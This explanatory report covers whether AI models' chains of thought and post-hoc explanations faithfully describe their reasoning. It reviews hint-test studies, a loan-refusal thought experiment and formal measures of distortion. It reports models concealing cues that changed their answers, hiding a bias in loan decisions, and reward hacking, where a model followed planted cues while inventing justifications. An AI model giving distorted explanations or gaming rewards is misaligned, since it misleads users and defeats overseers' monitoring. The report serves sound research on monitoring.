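# Detecting distortion in AI systems' explanations of their own reasoning

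## An explanation and the process it describes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce both answers and reasons for those answers in ordinary prose. A self-explanation is text a model produces about how or why it reached its own output. People read self-explanations to decide whether to trust an answer, and developers read them for signs that a model is going wrong. Both uses assume that the explanation is true of the model, but a model can reach an answer through one process and output a description of a different one. *Distortion* here means the difference between the model's actual processing and what an explanation leads a reader to believe about it.

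How common distortion is and who can notice it are empirical questions, but they make little sense without a rough idea of what a model does when it writes.

### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text it has received into a long list of numbers and passes those lists through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. At the end comes a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the program picks one, usually with some randomness. It appends that token to the text and runs the calculation again to get the next one. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

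$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". The loop runs until the answer is complete.

A language model keeps no log of how it reaches an answer. In a conventional program, a programmer can add a line that prints a variable when the program uses it, and the printout is reliable because it shows the actual value in use. But if a language model writes "I compared the applicant's income with the size of the loan", it generates that sentence through the same token-by-token prediction as the rest of its text, and no component checks the sentence against the activations that led to the answer.

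The activations behind a model's answer are available again while it writes its explanation, so a true explanation is possible. Levy and colleagues say that the model's internal states last for a single pass through the loop, and that the next pass rebuilds them exactly from the text. (Real systems store some of these states to save computation, but everything stored could be regenerated from the text.) However, little in ordinary training rewards a true explanation. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute the persuasiveness of self-explanations to the large amount of human writing that models learn from and to later training on human feedback. Both reward text that resembles a person's reasoning. The people giving the feedback cannot see the activations, so they cannot reward explanations for matching them.

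### Three texts that readers take for the explanation

A *chain of thought*, or reasoning trace, is the text a model writes before its final answer. The technique dates from 2022. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how users could prompt a model to write one by showing it a few worked examples, or just by adding "Let's think step by step", and how this improved results on hard problems. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write one without such prompting because their developers trained them to.

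The chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the input from which the model predicts it, so it can change the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on three openly available models in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always include Einstein. At the start of the chain of thought, they inserted an instruction to leave him out on the grounds that he was human and the model hated humans. Across 50 questions of this type, the share of lists that included the expected name fell from over 99% to between about 8% and 26%, depending on the model.

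Other evidence suggests that much of the text in a chain of thought can have little effect on the answer. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, describes a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a blunt order to omit a name is hard for a model to ignore, while a third re-check of a sum may change nothing. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that contribute to the computation from traces that mainly rationalise an answer the model would have given anyway.

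A reasoning trace can help a model reach an answer without describing how the model reached it. Levy and colleagues imagine a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word before each reset. That person would write down whatever they need for the next round, perhaps in private shorthand, and would leave most of the mental arithmetic off the board. Levy and colleagues also describe a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. The program reads the list so far (1, 1, 2, 5, 14) and appends the next term, 42. It needs every number on the list to compute 42, yet the list does not reveal the formula. If the program added 10 to everything it wrote and subtracted 10 from everything it read, it would work just as well, but the written numbers would mislead anyone who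 took them at face value. From this argument and the experimental record, Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. The argument supports only the weaker claim that they need not be faithful, so a reader cannot assume that they are.

Most users of commercial systems see only a summary of the chain of thought, or nothing. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, a different model writes the summary, no setting returns the original text, and on newer models even the summary is hidden unless a developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary on request. It is easy to confuse a summary with the original. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought behind a mathematical proof, but the magazine points out that the released text was a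 "rewritten summary" that two human experts had prepared with the help of another OpenAI model.

Summarizing a chain of thought can introduce further distortion, since the summary might omit the deciding consideration. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers cannot check this without the originals. This lack of access is also why much of the outside research, including that of Hao and colleagues, uses open models.

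A *post-hoc explanation* is a model's response when someone asks why it gave an earlier answer. The product's design affects what the model can base this explanation on. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not receive the chain of thought from earlier turns when the user sends a new message, so they write the explanation from the question and answer alone. Later models keep the earlier reasoning by default.

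Keeping the reasoning in context does not guarantee that the explanation will draw on it. Hao and colleagues then asked their models why Einstein was missing. A typical reply was that he overshadowed other scientists who also deserved a mention, which had nothing to do with the planted passage. One of the rare candid replies described the passage and located it in the model's private "think" section, so the model evidently had access to the text. However, the passage was offensive and a researcher had written it, and a model might treat its own reasoning differently. The result does show that the chain of thought and the post-hoc explanation are separate texts that can give conflicting accounts of the same answer, so a finding about one does not automatically apply to the other.

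### Correct, plausible, faithful

People who ask whether an explanation is "right" may be asking whether the answer it accompanies is correct, whether the explanation is *plausible* (convincing to a reader), or whether it is *faithful* (correctly describes what produced the output). The correctness of the answer varies independently of the other two. Agarwal and colleagues, who take their notion of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), stress that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

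*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the source of most of the cases in the table. Several involve finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm.

| Case | Answer correct? | Explanation plausible? | Explanation faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle: the model works out 13, adds the sides and answers 30, and those steps did produce the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
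| 36 + 59: the model answers 95 partly by a learned shortcut and describes carrying the one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Triangle: the model writes 16 for the third side, later uses 13 without comment, and answers 30 | Yes | Not to a careful reader | No |
| Triangle: the model copies 32 from a false line in the question and presents it as its own sum | No | Yes, unless the reader adds up | No |
| Triangle: the model copies 32 and states that it took the figure from the question | No | Yes | Yes |

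In the addition case, Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, working digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues classify this as a failure of the chain of thought, but the model's description was a post-hoc explanation. Both methods give 95, so someone checking only the answer would have no reason to doubt that explanation.

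The last row changes one detail of the row above it and shows the reverse combination, a wrong answer with a true account of its origin. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) allows for this combination by treating a trace's validity and faithfulness as separate properties, so a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. Such an account is useful because it leads the reader straight to the false line in the question, whereas the account in the row above encourages the reader to look for a mistake in the model's arithmetic.

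Evidence about how well people catch wrong answers therefore doesn't show how well they catch false accounts of a model's reasoning. Someone who knows geometry can reject 32 cm without knowing anything about the model, but that knowledge doesn't help them check the model's account of how it added 36 and 59.

### A loan refusal

The problem is easier to handle in an invented case, where the true process is known. A lender uses a program that decides loan applications by postcode alone. It refuses applicants whose postcode is on a certain list and approves everyone else.

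A program refuses an applicant who lives in a listed postcode and is eight months into a new job. The accompanying explanation gives short employment history as the reason. If someone resubmits the application with only the postcode changed, the program approves it. The program still refuses the application if someone keeps the original postcode but changes the eight months to ten years.

The explanation is plausible because lenders do worry about short employment, and this applicant's employment is short. Its only false claim is that short employment caused the refusal, but that is enough to do harm. The applicant may stay in the job for two years, apply again and be refused again. An official who reads a thousand such letters looking for discrimination by neighbourhood will find no mention of neighbourhoods.

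The example matters in credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, officially interprets Regulation B, the American rule on equal credit opportunity, as requiring lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders who use complex algorithms owe applicants an accurate statement of reasons, as other lenders do. In this report's terms, a reason that is plausible but not faithful would not satisfy that requirement.

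Something similar but messier happens with real models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as loan officers on synthetic applications and varied one attribute at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 reached opposite decisions on two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as a weakness outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason.

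The loan program differs from this in two ways. First, its rule is absolute, while the religion sentence shifted approvals by only 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications, and most decisions stayed the same. Second, its rule is known, while nobody has the rule for Claude Sonnet 4. Since models choose tokens partly at random, a single flipped decision could be chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues needed a statistical test over many pairs to show that the sentence had an effect. With the loan program, changing one postcode and checking the code is enough to show that the postcode affects the decision.

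### How often it happens, and how often anyone notices

The loan program also helps distinguish two quantities that are often confused in discussions of trust in AI. One is how often explanations are distorted. Suppose the program refuses 1,000 people, all because of their postcodes, but tells 200 of them that the reason was their employment and gives the other 800 the true reason. Then 20% of its explanations are distorted. For language models, researchers estimate this kind of rate by planting a cue in a question and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

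The other is how often a checker notices the distortion. The checker may be an applicant reading the letter, an auditor with further documents about the same decision, a tester who can resubmit applications, or an engineer who can open the code, and they would probably perform very differently. Two numbers describe any checker's performance. The *hit rate* is the share of distorted explanations that the checker flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of faithful explanations that the checker flags by mistake. A checker who flags 150 of the 200 false letters and 80 of the 800 true ones has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

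A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Someone who distrusts every letter has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Whenever the two rates are equal, a flag doesn't help identify which letters are false, however high the hit rate is.

Even both rates together do not tell a checker how far to believe a flag, because that depends on how common distortion is. If $d$ is the share of explanations that are distorted, $H$ the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

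$$\frac{dH}{dH + (1-d)F}$$

For the checker above, this is 150 out of 230, or about 65%. If the program gives the false reason to only 20 people in 1,000, the same checker flags 15 of the 20 false letters and 98 of the 980 true ones, so only about 13% of its flags are right.

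## Faithfulness and the forms of distortion

Evaluators can count a checker's hits and false alarms only after sorting the explanations into distorted and faithful ones. For a language model, that sorting depends on what "faithful" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defined a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They were writing mostly about explanations that are not in prose, such as heat maps that colour the words of an input by their supposed importance, but the definition also applies to prose. They ruled out having people judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

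Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

The definition doesn't specify what a "reasoning process" is or when two reasoning processes count as the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests relied on unstated assumptions, for example that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful even for arithmetic, because a program that carries digits and a program that looks up sums in a complete table always give the same answers by different methods.

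They also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the process and loses information, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and a determined researcher can find a counterexample to any method. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and argued for judging faithfulness by degree. An explanation might be faithful enough for one model on one task, or on one set of similar inputs.

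Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, offer one such scale for chains of thought. They estimate how strongly each step, and the final answer, depends on the steps before it. $D_2$ is the dependence on earlier steps that logically support the new one, and $D_1$ is the dependence on any other earlier steps. The unfaithful share is $D_1/(D_1+D_2)$, which is 0 when the model relies only on the support shown in its text. The calculation takes the question as given, though, so a cue in the question that directly affects the answer does not raise the score.

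### Producing the answer and describing what produced it

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess et al., 2025) distinguishes two properties that are both called faithfulness. A reasoning trace is *causally faithful* if the model's answer depends on it. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* if it correctly describes how the model decided. Only text that comes before the answer can be causally faithful, but a post-hoc explanation can still be explanatorily faithful.

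If the loan program refuses an applicant and then sends a letter that names the postcode, the letter is explanatorily faithful. The letter played no part in the decision, so it is not causally faithful.

For the reverse, suppose another lender uses a language model that writes a paragraph about each application before deciding. A listed postcode makes the model write harshly about whatever weakness it finds in the file, here the applicant's eight months of employment, and the harsh paragraph makes it refuse the loan. If someone swaps in the milder paragraph that the model writes for the same file with a different postcode, the model approves the loan. The harsh paragraph is causally faithful because it helped produce the refusal, but anyone who reads it will conclude that the applicant was refused because of their short employment, not their postcode.

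Distortion is a problem of explanatory faithfulness, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure. Existing work suggests that explanations are more faithful when the answer depends on them. But in a summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues give a reason not to rely on this causal link. They expect more capable models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so that fewer explanations will affect the answer.

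### Four forms of distortion

An explanation can leave out a cause (*omission*), name something that played no part (*fabrication*), misstate how much each real reason counted (*wrong weighting*), or present reasoning as leading to an answer that was already fixed (*false order*). The original loan letter combined omission with fabrication, so showing each form separately requires examples with slightly different lenders.

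| Form | How the program decides | Explanation to the applicant | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Refuses if the postcode is listed and income is below a limit | "Your income is below our limit" | Moving house would make no difference |
| Fabrication | Refuses if the postcode is listed | "Your postcode and your short employment" | Time in the job counts |
| Wrong weighting | Gives 45 points for a listed postcode and 10 for each minor weakness, and refuses at 50 | "Mainly your short employment, and slightly your postcode" | The postcode hardly matters |
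| False order | Refuses as soon as it reads a listed postcode | A page that weighs income, debts, job and postcode in turn, then refuses because of the postcode | A stronger file could have tipped the balance |

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) says that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if the factor influenced the decision, a rule that covers both omission and fabrication. The "only if" matters because, as Siegel and colleagues point out, a model could pass any test that penalises only omission by repeating the whole input as its explanation. They prefer to measure, over many cases, the correlation between whether a factor changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it, which gives a model no credit for mentioning everything.

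A rule that checks only whether an explanation mentions each factor can miss wrong weighting. The applicant in the table has 55 points, and removing either the postcode or the short employment brings the total below 50. Both factors changed the decision and the letter mentions both, so the letter passes. Yet the program refuses people in listed postcodes for a single weakness, and refuses people elsewhere only if they have five. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) comes closer to measuring weighting by comparing the size of each concept's effect with how often the model's explanations mention it. But frequency is a rough substitute for emphasis, and a lender that always mentioned the postcode and always played it down could mislead applicants without being caught.

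In the false-order case, the letter gives the right cause but misdescribes the process, because no balancing took place. Barez and colleagues call this failure "answer-first" and warn that checking whether each step follows from the last is not enough to catch it, because a model can write logical steps towards a conclusion it has already reached. Showing that an answer was fixed early requires other evidence, such as readings of the model's activations. An ordinary post-hoc explanation has this fault only if it describes a deliberation that never happened.

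Real explanations often combine more than one form of distortion. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning about the paired loan applications omitted religion and weighted the debt-to-income ratio inconsistently.

### Does leaving out a cue make an explanation unfaithful?

Most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful come from hint tests, with a planted cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". The inference goes like this:

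1. The model gives one answer without the cue and switches to the suggested answer when the cue is present.
2. So the cue was a cause of the answer.
3. A faithful explanation discloses every relevant cause.
4. This explanation does not disclose the cue.
5. So this explanation is unfaithful.

The step from 1 to 2 is not fully secure, because a single switch could be due to chance, as with the flipped loan decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that removing a comma from the input can unexpectedly change the output. Premise 4 depends on the reader interpreting the explanations correctly, and in large experiments the reader is usually another model.

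The main dispute is over premise 3. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many components at once, so any explanation in linear prose must compress it and leave out some influences. They add that a cue can shape the steps of a chain of thought without being named in them, in which case the steps may still reflect how the model reached its answer.

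They planted three kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions: the professor's opinion, a line of metadata giving the answer, and black squares marking the suggested option. At least 80% of the explanations from their three smaller models failed the mention criterion. They then applied two other tests to the failures. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. In the other, they retrained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and counted the chain as faithful if forgetting any step changed the answer the model gave without a chain.

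Adding up their counts over all cues and question sets gives these totals:

| Model | Rated faithful by the three-dots test | Rated faithful by the forgetting test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 151 of 587 (26%) | Not run |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32 of 890 (4%) | Not run |

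The finding that other metrics rated more than half of the failures as faithful holds overall for two small Llama models on the forgetting test. It also holds in particular settings elsewhere, such as Qwen3-32B with black squares on one question set, where 47 of 65 chains passed the three-dots test. The figure for Llama-3-8B is based on only 122 of that model's 2,503 failures, because the forgetting test applies only where the chain is not empty and the model gives the same answer with and without it. The test is also lenient, because a chain needs only one influential step to pass, so longer chains have more chances.

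These results don't refute the charge of omission, because the tests don't measure omission. The three-dots test measures causal faithfulness. The forgetting test comes closer to measuring explanatory faithfulness, since it shows that the answer draws on something in the text, but a chain can pass it and still omit the cue that changed the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis shows how that can happen. Let $x$ be the question without the cue and $x_h$ the question with it. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought that the model writes for each, and let $p$ be the probability it then gives to the suggested answer. Averaging over questions,

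$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)]$$

Adding the cue while keeping the old chain measures the direct effect. Inserting the chain that the cue produced, while leaving out the cue, measures the indirect effect. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three smaller models on every question set, even when the chain never mentioned the professor. With the metadata cue, the direct effect was usually larger.

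Chains of thought that don't mention the cue can therefore still contribute to the answer. But they then resemble the harsh paragraph about employment, which also reflected an unstated influence. In one example from Zaman and Srivastava, the cue led a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be free of obstructions. The reinterpretation may well have led to the answer, but a reader would think the model had simply misunderstood the phrase and wouldn't know that a hint was involved.

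Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 chains per question to estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the cue. With the professor's opinion as the cue, the estimate for Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at $k = 16$. They treat the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but the estimate will rise for any model that occasionally mentions the cue. A model that mentioned it at random in 13% of its chains would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and a user normally sees only one chain. For the smaller models, the estimates barely rose with $k$ when the cue was metadata or black squares, which by Zaman and Srivastava's reasoning suggests real unfaithfulness.

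Their experiment also illustrates the trouble with premise 4. They checked the model that looked for mentions of the cue against human readings of 100 chains. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When they restricted the analysis to chains without any of the cue's words, the overall pattern stayed the same.

Zaman and Srivastava seem right that failing to mention a factor does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Whether an omission distorts depends on what readers expect the explanation to cover. No one expects a loan letter to list every input to a calculation, but an applicant told that the reason was income will conclude that the postcode played no part.

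### Where the definitions strain

Some explanations describe the process inaccurately but predict the result well. The lender with the points system could write, "We refuse applicants from your postcode unless their file has no weaknesses." This leaves out the points and the fact that any applicant with five weaknesses is refused, but if few applicants have that many, it predicts nearly every decision. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and the letter does well by that standard. It also has the sort of limited faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to allow.

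However, a rule can predict well and still name the wrong cause. If the postcodes on a lender's list happen to be the ones north of a river, "we refuse applicants from north of the river" predicts its decisions just as well until the lender adds a postcode to the south. How well prediction tests faithfulness therefore depends on the range of cases tried.

Other explanations are true in every sentence and still mislead. Suppose the original program's letter reads, "You have been in your job for eight months. Applicants with longer employment repay more often." Both sentences could be correct, and neither claims that employment caused the refusal, but the applicant will draw that conclusion. Checking the letter line by line would find no error, which is a reason to define distortion by what an explanation leads a reader to believe. This definition relies on people only to say what a letter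 implies, which they are good at. They can't tell from the letter whether the implication is true of the program, so the definition still excludes that judgement, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

The hardest cases are processes that may have no accurate description in ordinary words. If deleting a comma changes an answer, "because of the comma" names a cause but doesn't explain the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats explanations as inherently simplified approximations. A rough description can still be accurate in what it covers. Researchers described in a sentence or two how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and the model could have given the same summary instead of describing the method taught in school. When even a rough description isn't possible, a model can still write that it does not know how it arrived at the answer. This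 is an omission under the mention rule, but it is uninformative rather than distorted because it gives the reader no false belief about the process.

### The case against chain of thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound by the norms of correct reasoning, the conclusion depends on those steps, and the steps disclose all the relevant causes. The last condition does not require a one-to-one match with the internal computation.

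The soundness condition is questionable because it would rule out the accurate account from the model that admitted copying a wrong perimeter. Jacovi and Goldberg held instead that an evaluation should treat explanations of right and wrong predictions the same way. Most of the examples that Barez and colleagues collect would still count as unfaithful without the condition, though, since they usually also involve a hidden cause or an invented step. In one, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and made up arithmetic that ended in 4.

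Barez and colleagues also argue that the mismatch has a structural cause, because a model can pursue several routes to an answer in parallel while a chain of thought describes only one. They cite an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. The step may have been irrelevant, or it may have described one real route and the model switched to another when the step was deleted. Because of this kind of self-repair, which Barez and colleagues discuss, deleting steps can make an explanation look less faithful than it was.

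They also worry about how people use chains of thought. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. They recommend against treating a chain of thought as sufficient for interpretation without further verification, but they would keep it because it helps communication.

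Some argue that an explanation's usefulness matters more than its faithfulness. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying from similar cases and then justify it with textbook medicine, which gives a doctor something to check. Barez and colleagues respond that this can encourage too much trust and hide systematic bias. Prioritizing usefulness is reasonable when the doctor only wants to know whether the diagnosis is correct. But the textbook justification doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model will go wrong with the next patient, because that depends on how the model copies from similar cases.

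Another reply is that the chain of thought is part of the computation on hard problems, since models often fail to solve them without it. Barez and colleagues accept that this may be true and that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. But the reply mainly supports causal faithfulness.

Researchers also disagree about whether the problem will shrink as models improve. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that larger models give less faithful explanations. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger and more capable ones were more faithful on every metric they used. Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness improved steadily with size in one family of open models but showed no clear trend among commercial ones. The three groups measured different things, so their results may not conflict.

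The three papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest, and Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind co-authored all of them. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations from all 18 models they tested helped other models predict their behaviour, which counts against dismissing such explanations altogether. They also found that 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

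## Testing explanations by changing the input

Someone can expose the false reason in the loan letter by resubmitting the application with a different postcode and getting the loan. Researchers can test a language model in much the same way. They ask it a question twice with one thing changed, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the change. They don't need the model's code or activations, so the approach works on commercial systems as well as open ones. In the hint test, the change is an added cue.

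### How a hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large hint test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are openly available. His procedure had four steps:

1. **Baseline.** The model answers a multiple-choice question as written. Young used 300 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.
2. **Cue.** The model gets the same question with a cue that points to one option. Young chose a wrong option at random for each question and kept it for every cue. In one version, a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believes that this option is the answer.
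3. **Selection.** The tester keeps only the cases in which the model gave a different answer at baseline and the suggested answer after the cue. Of Young's 29,880 runs with a cue in words, 10,276 passed.
4. **Judgement.** Someone reads the explanation in each remaining case and decides whether it acknowledges the cue. In large experiments, a program does this.

The disclosure rate is then

$$D = \frac{\text{selected cases in which the explanation acknowledges the cue}}{\text{selected cases}}$$

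Some of the selected answers would have changed to the suggested option by chance, even without the cue. In those cases there is no influence to disclose, but an explanation that doesn't mention the cue still lowers $D$.

A correction is possible if accidental changes are equally likely to land on any option the model did not choose at first. Take the questions on which the baseline answer differed from the suggested one, and let $n$ be the number of options. Let $p$ be the share of these questions on which the answer moves to the suggested option, and $q$ the share on which it moves to one of the $n-2$ remaining options. Accidental moves to the suggested option then happen on about $q/(n-2)$ of the questions, so the share of selected cases that the cue really caused is

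$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

and the corrected disclosure rate is $D/\alpha$, capped at 1. Suppose that on 1,000 questions with four options, 200 answers move to the suggested option and 40 move to the other two. About 20 of the 200 moves were accidental, so $\alpha$ is 0.9. If 45 explanations acknowledge the cue, the raw rate is 22.5% and the corrected rate is 25%.

The assumption fails when the cue points to the right answer. A model that got the question wrong the first time may get it right the second time without using the cue, so accidental changes will favour the suggested option and the correction will be too small.

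Young's disclosure rates have no such correction, but his data allow a rough check. One of his six cues added no words and only reordered the options so that the target came first. It moved the answer to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If the same number of answers would have moved by accident under any cue, they would be a small share of the 2,034 cases selected for the professor's opinion, but more than a quarter of the 650 selected for a cue claiming that the model had chosen the target in an earlier conversation. Removing 186 accidental cases from those 650 would raise the disclosure rate from 36% to about 50%.

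Selection also excludes every case in which the model kept its original answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept a correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of instances, and many of them didn't mention the cue there either. These omissions are hard to interpret because the cue may have had no effect, in which case it needs no mention, or it may have made the model much less confident without changing its answer. A test based only on the chosen option won't detect that loss of confidence.

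### What hint tests have found

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. Their cues included sample questions whose answers followed a positional pattern, and the models' explanations rarely mentioned the cues that had changed their answers. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if a planted cue changes the answer while the reasoning text stays roughly the same, the text can't be the only route from the question to the answer.

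In April 2025, Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some cues were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were meant to be more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. Averaged over all cues, Claude mentioned the cue in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%. For the class of cues that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

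The chains of thought that left out the cue were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then tested whether training could increase disclosure. Its researchers suspected that a model that relied more on its chain of thought would also disclose more in it, so they trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct answers. Disclosure at first rose, in relative terms, by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but it levelled off without exceeding 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

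In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its training reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They planted cues to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. The model learned to follow the cues on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. It often made up a justification instead. In Anthropic's example, the model is asked which of four things increases cancer risk, a cue points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the cue. A reader without medical knowledge might accept both the answer and the model's account of how it got there. The training reward depended only on the answer, so it did not encourage honest explanations.

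Young found much higher disclosure rates in early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each explanation acknowledged the cue, and it counted 69.7% of all selected cases as doing so. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) differed by almost 25 percentage points.

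These rates describe the text that a model writes before its answer, which many users never see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched that thinking text and the final answer separately for words related to the cue. He used nearly the same data, 10,506 cases in which a model gave the suggested wrong answer:

| Where the cue words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
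| Both | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The share of cases with cue words only in the thinking text also differed a lot between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 final answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained a cue word, although 93% of its thinking texts did.

The gap is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. The search counted ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation" as mentions of a cue, though they can appear in a discussion of physics or law that has nothing to do with one. Thinking texts often run to thousands of tokens, so they are more likely to contain such a word by accident. A final answer without a cue word is also not always a distortion. An answer that is just a letter doesn't explain how the model chose it, whereas one that argues for the letter but omits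 the answer key the model relied on gives the reader a false belief about that choice.

### Why the rates are not comparable

DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the cue in 39% of cases in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that R1 may have changed since Anthropic's test, and that his judge defined acknowledgment more broadly.

The wording of a cue can greatly affect how often models disclose it. Young's unauthorized-access cue instructed the model to use the leaked answer, whereas Anthropic's left the choice to the model. Young's cue had the highest disclosure rate in that study, at 79.4% across the 12 models, while R1's rate for the corresponding class of cues in Anthropic's test was 19%. The type of cue can also matter more than the choice of model. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed the cue in 96.4% of cases when the cue described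 what the grading system expected, but in only 24.2% when the cue was the professor's opinion. An average over cues therefore depends on which cues the tester included and how many cases each one produced.

The two tests also differed in that Anthropic used both correct and incorrect cues, while Young used only incorrect ones. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, including correct cues would lower the disclosure rate, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures for R1.

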